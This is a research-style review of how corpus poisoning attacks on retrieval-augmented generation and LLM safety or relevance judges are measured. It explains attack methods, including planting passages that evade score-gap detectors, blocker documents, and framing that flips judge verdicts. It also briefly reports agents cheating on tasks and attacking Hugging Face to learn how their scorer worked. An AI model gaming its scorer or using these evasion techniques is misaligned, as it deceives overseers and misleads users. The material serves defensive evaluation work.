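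A developer can also compare the identifiers of the retrieved documents with a list of the correct ones. This check would catch the leaflet, which would not be on the list. But if the attacker had changed the figure on an approved page instead of adding a new document, the identifier would still match.

All three checks need someone to prepare a reference in advance, but an attacker can choose a question that has none. Testers are better off when they plant the documents themselves, because they know which passages are false and what answer those passages promote.

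### Measuring corpus poisoning

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the form of corpus poisoning that most later tests use. The attacker picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false target answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add passages to the collection but can't read the rest of it or query the model. The attacker writes each passage both to be retrieved and to make the model give the target answer.

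Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones and report an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia.

Some of the damage can happen before the model reads anything. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document that resembles the question can push legitimate evidence out of the top *k*. The leaflet displaced the genuine dose passage this way. The paper therefore measures how much genuine evidence is still retrieved as well as how often planted passages appear.

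*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses six measures, three for the retriever and three for the answer. The last column applies them to the leaflet, using invented similarity scores.

| Measure | Definition | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Poison@k | Whether a planted passage is among the top *k* | Yes |
| Poison Rank | Position of the planted passage | 1 |
| Score Margin | Similarity of the best planted passage minus that of the best clean one | 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04 |
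| Abstention Rate | Share of questions the model declines to answer | 0 of 1 |
| Correct Answer Rate | Share answered correctly | 0 of 1 |
| ASR | Share answered as the attacker wanted | 1 of 1 |

The last three rates don't have to add up to 100%. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a question about a festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's target was Pongal. The model named a third festival, so its answer was wrong even though the attack hadn't achieved its goal.

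Pereira and colleagues calculated the six measures for 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, number of passages, document collection, chunk settings and answering model. Retrieving five passages instead of two increased Poison@k by about 9 percentage points on average. The answering model had the largest effect on ASR, which was about 17 points higher for gpt-oss-120b than for Llama 4 Scout. gpt-oss-120b also abstained less often. Two systems can therefore retrieve the same planted passages but repeat them at very different rates. The study used one attack method and 100 matched pairs of questions, so the effects may differ in size for other attacks.

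Poison Rank, the average position of planted passages in the retrieved list, can be misleading by itself because it can look better even when more planted passages reach the model. When the system retrieved five passages instead of two, planted passages ranked almost one place lower on average, probably because a list of five includes planted passages in fourth or fifth place that a list of two leaves out.

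The stage at which a tester measures also matters. Many systems retrieve a long list of chunks and then use a re-ranker to choose which ones the model sees. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that many attacks become much weaker after re-ranking, even though their passages score highly in the first search. Poison@k measured on the first list can therefore greatly overstate how often a planted passage reaches the model.

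### When high precision is bad news

Studies of poisoning also report precision, recall and F1 for retrieval, but they count the planted passages as the ones to be found. If an attacker plants *m* passages, the system retrieves *k*, and *t* of the retrieved passages are planted, then

precision = *t* / *k*,

recall = *t* / *m*,

F1 = 2*t* / (*m* + *k*).

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. A high F1 is good in an ordinary test of a retriever, but here it means that the attacker's passages make up most of the retrieved context.

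The highest possible F1 depends on how many passages the attacker plants. When five passages are retrieved and only one was planted, *t* is at most 1, so the maximum F1 is 2/(1 + 5), or 0.33. With five planted passages, the maximum F1 is 1. The leaflet scored only 0.33 even though it ranked first and changed the answer. An F1 of 0.33 can therefore describe either an attack that got its only passage retrieved or one that mostly failed, and a reader needs *m* and *k* to tell them apart.

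### The same attack on a fuller collection

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on 15 datasets. Five were standard question sets, and the other ten were versions of these with extra passages containing the correct answers. The table shows the results for the basic version of PoisonedRAG on NQ.

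| Collection | Correct answers | ASR | F1 of planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 62% | 0.96 |
| Medium expansion | 65% | 11% | 0.48 |
| Large expansion | 89% | 3% | 0.19 |

Without an attack, most questions in the original collection had only one correct passage among the top five. The expanded collections had more correct passages, which competed with the planted ones for places in the context and gave the model evidence against them. A hospital whose document collection has twenty pages with the correct dose would probably be harder to attack this way than one with a single such page, even if both used the same software.

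Zhang and colleagues obtained an attack success rate (ASR) of 62% for corpus poisoning, where the original paper reported 97%. They think the difference comes from the answering model, since the one used in the original experiments is no longer available. An ASR for corpus poisoning therefore depends on the model and document collection as well as the attack.

F1 didn't reliably predict which attack would succeed. On the medium expansion, the CorruptRAG-AK attack had a lower F1 than PoisonedRAG (0.40 against 0.48) but a higher attack success rate (50% against 11%). Its passages reached the context less often, but when they did, they changed the answer far more often.

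Some attackers want the system to stop answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, planted "blocker" documents to cause this, and found that existing safety metrics for language models do not capture the weakness. Many of those metrics count a refusal as safe. If a blocker document made the assistant refuse every question about paracetamol, a tester who counted only harmful answers would find none, even though patients with ordinary questions would get no help. A high abstention rate can therefore result from caution or from an attack.

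### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

The simplest way to judge whether a poisoning attack succeeded is to check whether the system's answer contains the attacker's target answer. Zou and colleagues used this rule and compared its results with their own reading of the answers. The two success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, which is good agreement, but the systems they tested had no defences.

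A defended system is more likely to discuss conflicting evidence. The answer "The leaflet allows 8 g, but the usual limit is 4 g" contains the attacker's figure, so the rule would count it as a successful attack, even though it gives the patient the correct limit and a warning about the false one.

Searching for the correct answer as well introduces the opposite error. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a rule that records a failed attack whenever the correct answer appears. One response hedged between the correct date, 1850, and the attacker's answer, and the rule recorded the attack as an outright failure. In another, the model endorsed the attacker's target, a longer phrase that contained the correct answer, "midpiece". The rule found that word and again recorded a failed attack. The same error would occur if the false leaflet gave a limit of 14 g, because a search for "4 g" would match "14 g".

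An LLM judge can distinguish these cases, but only if it is instructed to. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) repeats its evaluation with an LLM judge because exact matching misses correct matches that are worded differently. The judge still counts an attack as successful if the response includes the attacker's answer. It would recognise "eight grams" as well as "8 g", but it could also count a warning about the leaflet as a successful attack.

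The judge in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) instead classifies each answer as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it or unclear. Three people labelled 100 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority agreed with the judge on 98. In both disagreements, the judge had labelled the answer an endorsement, while the majority saw only a hedged mention, so the reported ASR may be slightly too high. The judge had labelled only ten of the 100 answers unclear, so the sample is weak evidence of how people would classify borderline cases.

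### Four answers to each question

A defence can also cause failures. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an attack called Phantom, which tries to make the system refuse, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on Natural Questions (NQ) without a defence. The ASR rose to 30% with a defence that rewords the user's question. The rate doesn't show whether the planted passages or the rewording caused those refusals.

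Dahal and Xiong designed an evaluation that can separate such effects. They record four answers to every question, keeping the question, the attacker's target and the answering model the same:

- clean documents, no defence;
- clean documents, with the defence;
- poisoned documents, no defence;
- poisoned documents, with the defence.

An answer is "target-positive" if it contains the attacker's target or, in a second round of scoring, if an LLM judge finds that it endorses the target. Prevention, P, is the share of all questions for which the defence changes a target-positive answer to a negative one under poisoning. Introduction, J, is the share for which it does the reverse. The net reduction is

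N = P − J,

which equals the target-positive rate without the defence minus the rate with it. The clean-side change, H, is the increase in target-positive answers that the defence causes when the documents are clean. A good defence has a high N and an H of zero or less.

The main experiment used PoisonedRAG passages with 100 questions from NQ and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. Llama-3-8B answered them from five retrieved passages. One of the defences, TrustRAG, removes suspicious passages and then compares what remains with the model's own knowledge. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, string matching produced these counts of target-positive answers:

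| Documents | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Poisoned | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 target-positive answers and introduced 20 others, so P and J are both 0.20 and N is 0. Reporting only the share of attacks prevented (20 of 60) would suggest that the defence stops a third of them.

H is 0.12 because the count on clean documents rose from 17 to 29 with the defence. This rise can also make the defence look better in a summary that reports only how much poisoning increases the count. Poisoning raised the count by 43 without the defence (from 17 to 60) but by only 31 with it (from 29 to 60). The increase is 12 points smaller only because the defended system did worse on clean documents.

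The clean condition also gives a corrected ASR. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the target string under poisoning, but in 14 of these cases it also appeared when the documents were clean. That leaves 46 cases where it appeared only under poisoning. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passage and ran the question again, the target disappeared in 45 of them.

The exact balance of 20 answers prevented and 20 introduced is partly an accident of one set-up. Dahal and Xiong repeated the test with two other ways of encoding the passages for retrieval. TrustRAG prevented 21 target-positive answers in each, but introduced only 10 in one and 12 in the other. Even in the original set-up, the 95% interval for N runs from −12 to 13 points. With five planted passages per question, the defence was clearly effective. It prevented 65 target-positive answers and introduced one, reducing the count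 from 96 to 32.

### When people read the answers

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers whose string label had changed. Sixteen of the 20 preventions were real, meaning that the undefended answer endorsed the target and the defended one did not. Only six of the 20 introductions were real. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, also scored all the saved answers for endorsement without being told which defence had produced them. The table gives the results with one planted passage. Numbers in brackets count the answers the judge labelled "uncertain".

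| Defence | HotpotQA, string | HotpotQA, judge | NQ, string | NQ, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

KeywordAgg answers from each passage or group of passages separately and combines the results. The cautionary prompt only tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

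String matching shows no benefit from TrustRAG on HotpotQA, but the judge counted 11 endorsements with it and 35 without. On NQ, the two methods rank the defences differently, with KeywordAgg producing fewer target strings than TrustRAG but more endorsements. By both measures, the cautionary prompt made the system easier to mislead.

The judge's count fell by 24 on HotpotQA, while the manual review implies a fall of only ten (16 real preventions minus six real introductions). These results are compatible because the review covered only answers whose string label changed, and another 40 answers contained the target both with and without TrustRAG. If the defence turned "the answer is X" into "one passage claims X, but this is doubtful", the string label stayed the same and the review didn't include the pair.

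### What the uncertain labels leave open

The comparison holds even if every "uncertain" TrustRAG answer is counted as an endorsement. On HotpotQA, the ten uncertain answers would bring TrustRAG's total to 21, still well below 35. On NQ, the gap would be much narrower, with at most 18 for TrustRAG and at least 20 for KeywordAgg. The results for the weaker systems are less clear with five planted passages on NQ. The judge labelled 59 answers as endorsements without a defence and 65 with the cautionary prompt, but it labelled another 25 and 29 "uncertain", enough to reverse the order.

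Human reviewers checked the judge on 100 answers, with extra cases from the groups most likely to be difficult. Five had no defined target. Of the other 95, the judge was uncertain about 26 and matched the human label on 64 of the remaining 69, a kappa of 0.74. Agreement was lower than in *Cordon-MAS*, but the sample was harder and the reviewers had to answer yes or no, so they could never agree with an "uncertain" label.

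The judge was much less useful for deciding whether an answer was correct. Dahal and Xiong tested the defences on 200 ordinary questions from each dataset to see how much they worsened the answers. The judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 139 on NQ were correct. Exact matching against the short reference answers would not help, because TrustRAG's answers had a median length of 170 words. The study therefore gives good evidence that TrustRAG reduces endorsements, but it does not show whether patients with ordinary questions would still get good answers.

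A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a defence might lower accuracy even when the retrieved documents are effectively clean. On NQ, Phantom's planted passages had an F1 of 0.00, so the retriever returned virtually none of them. Accuracy was 99% without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

Dahal and Xiong used only 100 questions per setting, and groups of ten questions shared planted passages, so results for different questions are not fully independent. They also adapted the defences to run on the same saved passages, so the figures are not exact measurements of TrustRAG or of RobustRAG, the system KeywordAgg comes from.

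Dahal and Xiong found a mistake in their own pipeline that shows how easily a defence can appear to work. An early version saved only the first line of each KeywordAgg answer, and the target appeared in 23 of 100 HotpotQA answers with one planted passage and in 26 with five. When they recovered the full answers, the counts were 60 and 91.

### Detectors that fail when the attacker plants more

Other defences check the retrieved passages before the model answers and make the system abstain if any look suspicious. The two best detectors in the study checked for retrieval scores that stood out from the rest. Dahal and Xiong used clean documents to set the threshold so that each detector would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary questions.

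On HotpotQA, each of the two detectors caught 59 of the 60 target-positive answers with one planted passage, but none of the 96 with five. On NQ, they caught about half with one planted passage and one of 92 with five. The detector that measures gaps between scores had a similar drop in a test with a different answering model, Mistral-7B.

Suppose a false leaflet has a similarity of 0.90 to the question and the four genuine passages retrieved with it score about 0.70. The gap makes the leaflet detectable. If the attacker plants five leaflets that all score about 0.90, the leaflets fill all five retrieved places and there is no gap. In the five-passage test on HotpotQA, every context consisted entirely of planted text.

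Even when Dahal and Xiong loosened the threshold enough to allow false alarms on about 20% of ordinary questions, no detector caught more than four of the 96. The area under the ROC curve for the two best detectors fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A detection rate measured with one planted passage is therefore almost useless for predicting detection when an attacker plants five.

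Most of these attacks could have changed the answer with fewer than five passages. In the five-passage test on HotpotQA, in all 96 cases, at least one of the planted passages reproduced the target answer by itself. The extra passages hid the attack from the detectors by removing the genuine text that would have made it stand out.

Inspecting each document separately would avoid this dependence on contrast, and it could work against passages that state the false answer outright. It is less likely to work when several plausible documents each weakly support a false claim, a case that Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*. Their documents showed fewer explicit signs of poisoning than those in a direct attack, yet still influenced the answers when the retriever returned them together. Poison@k records only whether at least one such document was present, so a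 tester would also have to count how many reached the context at once.

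## Can the scorer itself be misled?

An LLM judge reads the text it scores, so whoever wrote the text can influence the score. The judge receives its instructions and the response through the same channel, which NIST identifies as the weakness behind prompt injection. A faithfulness judge is more exposed because it also reads the retrieved passages, and an attacker may have planted one of them.

A judge can be misled by accident or on purpose. Some judges change their verdict when only the style of a response differs. An attacker may write text specifically to fool a judge, and a developer who keeps adjusting a system to raise its score may unknowingly exploit the judge's mistakes. Most of the studies below look for harmful responses that a judge passes as safe, which lower the ASR and make the target look better defended. The opposite error, marking safe responses as harmful, raises the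 ASR and makes the attack look more effective. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this error accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks.

### The same content in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human labels. They had a language model rewrite the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so nearly all the changes in the judges' accuracy came from style.

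The table gives each judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it labeled safe. The last column shows the worst result when Eiras and colleagues manipulated the responses to deceive the judge.

| Judge | Original | Storytelling style | Worst manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
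| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose the most with the change in style, by 0.24, so it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses. It also raised fewer false alarms on stories. On this sample, it would measure an ASR of 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories, although people judged half the responses harmful in each version. An attack that makes a model answer in fiction could therefore look weaker than it is just because of this error. Bin Safi's small judges made a similar error when they labelled harmful fictional answers as evasions.

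Style did not always make the judges worse. All four were slightly more accurate on bullet points, and Llama Guard 3 became stricter with stories, raising more false alarms. With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes the rate by 0.02, so the smaller differences may be chance.

Apologies have a larger effect when a judge compares two responses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven language models to choose the safer of two responses or declare a tie. The responses were identical except that one opened with an apology, so a tie was the right answer. They measured bias as the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost. This bias reached 97 to 98 points for GPT-4 Turbo and was close to zero for Command R Plus. Command R chose the version without the apology more often, by 49 points.

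Those pairs exaggerate the practical effect because the two responses differed only in the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared responses from different models and measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added an apology to its responses. The largest change was 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the win rate by up to 29 points, so a tester who compares models in pairs should run each comparison in both orders.

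The usual check against human labels would not have revealed these biases. The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often were not reliably less sensitive to apologies or order. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe responses in a labelled sample contain an apology, a judge that has learned to recognise apologies will agree with people as often as one that recognises safety.

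### Text written to fool the judge

The manipulations in *Know Thy Judge* left the harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, at 93%, but two of the three manipulations made it classify every harmful response as safe. The measured ASR would have been zero even though the sample contained 50 real successes. According to the abstract, the attacks completely fooled "some judges", but in the main results WildGuard is the only one of the four judges that was completely fooled. The HarmBench classifier missed fewer harmful responses in the standard tests, although its false negative rate reached 0.94 in an extreme version.

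Telling the judge to return a safe verdict had little effect on the four safety judges, whose false negative rates rose by at most 0.02. The same instruction worked on a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained only to return labels may be less likely to follow commands in the text.

An attacker could benefit from misleading the judge when a developer uses it as a filter in a live product, since harmful text would then reach the user. Eiras and colleagues assume either that the attacker controls the model or that a prompt can make the model add the misleading text. They think the second is likely feasible for some models but did not test it.

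Newer judges vary widely. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added short fixed texts to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies themselves. They measured the flip rate:

flip rate = correct verdicts that change after the addition / all correct verdicts.

They also scored the original replies three times to find out how often a judge changes its verdict on identical text. They count a flip rate as evidence of manipulation only if it clearly exceeds this background rate. The table gives the highest flip rate on harmful replies for five of their eight judges.

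| Judge | Highest flip rate | Background rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% (measured on altered replies) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The addition that worked best on GPT-4o mini was less than half as effective on Llama Guard 4, and the one that worked best on Llama Guard 4 flipped only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts. Each judge has its own weak points, so passing one such test is little evidence that a judge will pass another. The flip rate also depended on the subject. For disinformation, it was 46% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for Llama Guard 4, but neither judge changed a verdict on malware or hacking. GPT-4o mini had only 17 replies in that category, so its result could be due to chance.

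Some of these additions arguably make a claim of their own and so change what the message says, so Zhou and colleagues report separately the additions that only change the tone. These flipped 2.1% of verdicts for GPT-4o mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language models, which makes a change of tone alone a minor source of error for most judges in the study.

### Are trained classifiers safer than prompted judges?

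*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares the HarmBench classifier with three small open models prompted to act as judges. Three people labelled each of the 596 test responses, and the majority label was "harmful" for 270 of them, a true rate of 45%. Gao then added harmless framing around the harmful responses each judge had caught. In the table, precision and recall are Gao's figures, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

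| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR | Successes caught under every framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 0% |

The classifier overestimated the attack success rate, and the prompted judges underestimated it, in one case by a factor of 15. Between 57% and 100% of each prompted judge's correct verdicts flipped under at least one framing, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. The 100% figure is for Qwen2.5-3B, which had correctly flagged only 16 responses.

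The classifier did much worse against an attacker with access to its weights, which are public. An automated search flipped 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts (70%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 86%). Gao gave the search little computation, so a determined attacker could probably flip more.

Two people checked 80 of the flipped responses and disagreed on five. After settling those, they agreed that all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two of the five disagreements, the framing had misled one of the checkers too.

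Gao, the paper's only author, works at a company called Veyon Solutions. The comparison favours the classifier because the test set was built to validate it and Gao did not tune the prompts for the other judges. Part of those judges' low recall may come from the wording of the prompt. The test did not include larger commercial models.

A judge's type is a poor guide to how easily it can be misled, so testers have to check the particular judge with the particular prompt. Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted judges, but the other studies don't support that as a general rule. The trained classifiers WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 both had serious weaknesses, while results from Claude Haiku 4.5, a prompted general model, barely changed.

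### Relevance labels

Web publishers have long filled pages with popular search terms to rank higher, and the same trick can fool an automatic relevance labeller. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on passages of random words with the user's query inserted. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave the top grade, "perfectly relevant", to about 26% of these passages. GPT-4o was much harder to fool.

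GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with each other, so it would have passed an ordinary validation. But its "relevant" labels were wrong more often than its "not relevant" labels. With the simplest prompt, only 56% of its "relevant" labels were correct, compared with 92% of its "not relevant" ones. Across models and prompts, higher agreement with people tended to accompany fewer errors on the stuffed passages, but the correlation was too weak for agreement to replace a direct test.

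Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, confirmed that query words hardly affect GPT-4o. They found another weakness when they added unrelated sentences to passages that did answer the query. GPT-4o still gave 31% to 56% of these passages the top grade, depending on the number and position of the sentences. Adding a second unrelated sentence did not lower the rate. Llama-3.1-8B, although the weaker model, gave the top grade to only 13% to 25%.

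Tamber and Lin also report that GPT-4o gave more than 90% of the altered passages at least the second-highest grade. That grade is for answers that may be hidden among extraneous material, which describes these passages fairly well. This figure is less worrying, since only the passages given the highest grade were clearly misgraded.

Those mistakes matter for a system under attack. If someone added an instruction for AI systems to the hospital's genuine page on paracetamol doses, the page would still answer the patient's question, so a labeller might leave its grade at 3. Precision, recall and nDCG would then not change.

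### Faithfulness checkers

Researchers have tested several faithfulness metrics in a similar way, but apparently not Ragas. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examined six, including a version of *SummaC*, *MiniCheck* and a GPT-4o mini judge that rates a whole summary directly. Adding sentences with no content to a summary raised its score on most of them. For the entailment model and the specially trained checkers, the increase was often larger than the gain from switching to a model that wrote more accurate summaries.

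They also used pairs of summaries, one with a factual error and one in which a person had corrected it with as few changes as possible. A good metric should raise the score for the correction and leave it unchanged for a harmless rewording. GPT-4o mini did this consistently. *MiniCheck* raised the score for corrections but often lowered it when a rewording expressed the same fact with a negative.

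GPT-4o mini's weakness was its reliance on prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources rewritten to contain false facts, each paired with one text that agreed with the source and another that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported text higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the sources were accurate. This is direct evidence that a prompted judge sometimes relies on its training instead of the context. With the false leaflet, such an error would help the patient, but at about 3% it is far too rare to serve as a defence.

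Padding raised the faithfulness score of the long answer that contained the false 8 g limit. *Core* (2024) proposes a remedy for factual precision, a score with the same form as the Ragas ratio. The remedy is to count only claims that are informative and don't duplicate each other, so that a model can't raise its score with trivial or repeated facts.

It is an open question whether an attacker could manipulate Ragas's verdicts. An attacker could try to deceive the model that splits the answer into claims, the model that checks those claims, or both. Results for other prompted judges suggest that this needs testing, but we can't infer a failure rate for Ragas from them.

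### When tuning finds the judge's errors

A developer can exploit a judge's errors by choosing the version of a system that scores best. Suppose a hospital tries 20 prompts for its assistant, all with a true average faithfulness of 0.80. If the judge's error on each average is random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average, or roughly 0.84, and the hospital would report a four-point improvement that does not exist.

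Scoring the chosen prompt again on new questions would remove this kind of error, because the luck would not repeat. It would not help if the judge consistently overrated something, such as long answers, because a prompt that produced longer answers would win on the new questions too. Such consistent errors are common in the tests above. When Zhou and colleagues scored each altered reply three times, almost all of Llama Guard 4's flips occurred all three times.

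Training a model on a judge's scores applies the same pressure over many more attempts, and capable agents may also look for a scorer's weaknesses themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure. The figure rose to more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, and METR considered neither estimate robust. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

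### What the remedies leave

Changing the instructions produced the largest improvement. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a stricter rubric that told it to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content. The flip rate for the most effective addition fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The general instructions had already warned the model about that kind of reply, but the warning was not enough. Additions that made a refusal sound dangerous misled the model slightly more often under the stricter rubric, up to 2.3% of the time compared with 1.9% under the general instructions.

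Instructions may be less effective at changing what a judge counts as harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they largely kept their own boundary between safe and unsafe when told to apply a different one. A hospital that writes its own policy on medical advice should therefore check that the judge applies it.

Repeating the judgement helps very little. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, because most of the errors were the same each time.

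A panel of different models does better if they have opposing biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly on that basis. The majority vote was much less sensitive than most single judges and agreed with people about as well as the best of them, but it still favoured apologies and was affected by order. Choosing the judges also required knowing their biases in advance, and a new manipulation might affect all three alike.

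Another option is screening the text before the judge reads it. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect added content. The first, trained on varied sentences, missed about 1% or less of similar additions on most collections, but 8.9% on a collection about COVID-19. The second, trained on hateful sentences, missed 12% to 26% of ordinary added sentences. It also flagged 12.6% of the untouched passages in a collection of financial discussions, perhaps because of their coarse language. A hospital using such a filter would have to measure both missed additions and false alarms on its own documents.

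Keeping the judge's weights private would block the direct form of the search that broke the HarmBench classifier, but not the simpler manipulations, which needed no access to the judge. Testers can inexpensively measure how vulnerable a judge is to these simpler manipulations. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on their whole experiment, and the original human labels still apply because the harmful content stays the same.

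## How can scoring errors be corrected before systems or attacks are compared?

Testers usually publish an attack success rate (ASR) to support a comparative claim, such as that one system is safer than another or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, α. In the simplest case, α is the chance that a request of the kind under study gets a response that meets the true success criterion, *s*.

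They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the ASRs estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR estimates its own quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, even if it recruited more patients.

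### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in an earlier study of Llama 2 13B Chat. That study reported an ASR of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, the study generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, the study generated only one response per request.

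If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore looks nearly perfect.

To measure the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The attack success rate (ASR) for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature across the whole range, because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. For example, if 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 20% of requests have at least one success in 49 attempts. If every request instead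 succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR for a single response is still 20%, but almost 100% of requests have at least one success in 49 attempts.

Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The ASR was 83%. The original comparison had reported 31% for the unaltered requests, with one response each, and 88% for its best attack. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60%.

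Some of those 160 requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate the company's policy for only one of the ten requests labelled as prohibited political activity. Part of the 83% may therefore be answers that no policy forbids.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but repeated sampling also raises the ASR at an ordinary temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. With one response per request, neither a refusal-phrase rule nor a judge following the StrongREJECT rubric found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the rule gave an ASR of 100% and the judge 50%. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, so part of the increase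 came from scoring errors.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes would count an attack as achieving about 63% of its goals after 1,000 independent failed attempts at each (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63).

Counting any success in many attempts can still be the right measure, because a real attacker can try again. Nguyen and colleagues regard successes found through repetition as a safety problem that a single refusal hides. But a fair comparison must allow both sides the same number of attempts. In their tests on the Vicuna model, an attack that keeps rewriting the request beat a science-fiction template called DeepInception by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses and the template got one. When both could collect five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second test also cut the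 number of separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

### How judge errors change the ASR

Suppose two testers agree on the goals, the criterion and the number of attempts. Their judge can still distort the comparison. Of all responses, a share α are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them. It also flags a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of the other 1 − α. Adding the two groups gives

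expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. Attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The error rates in the table follow from their published accuracy and ASRs.

| | α | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
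| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

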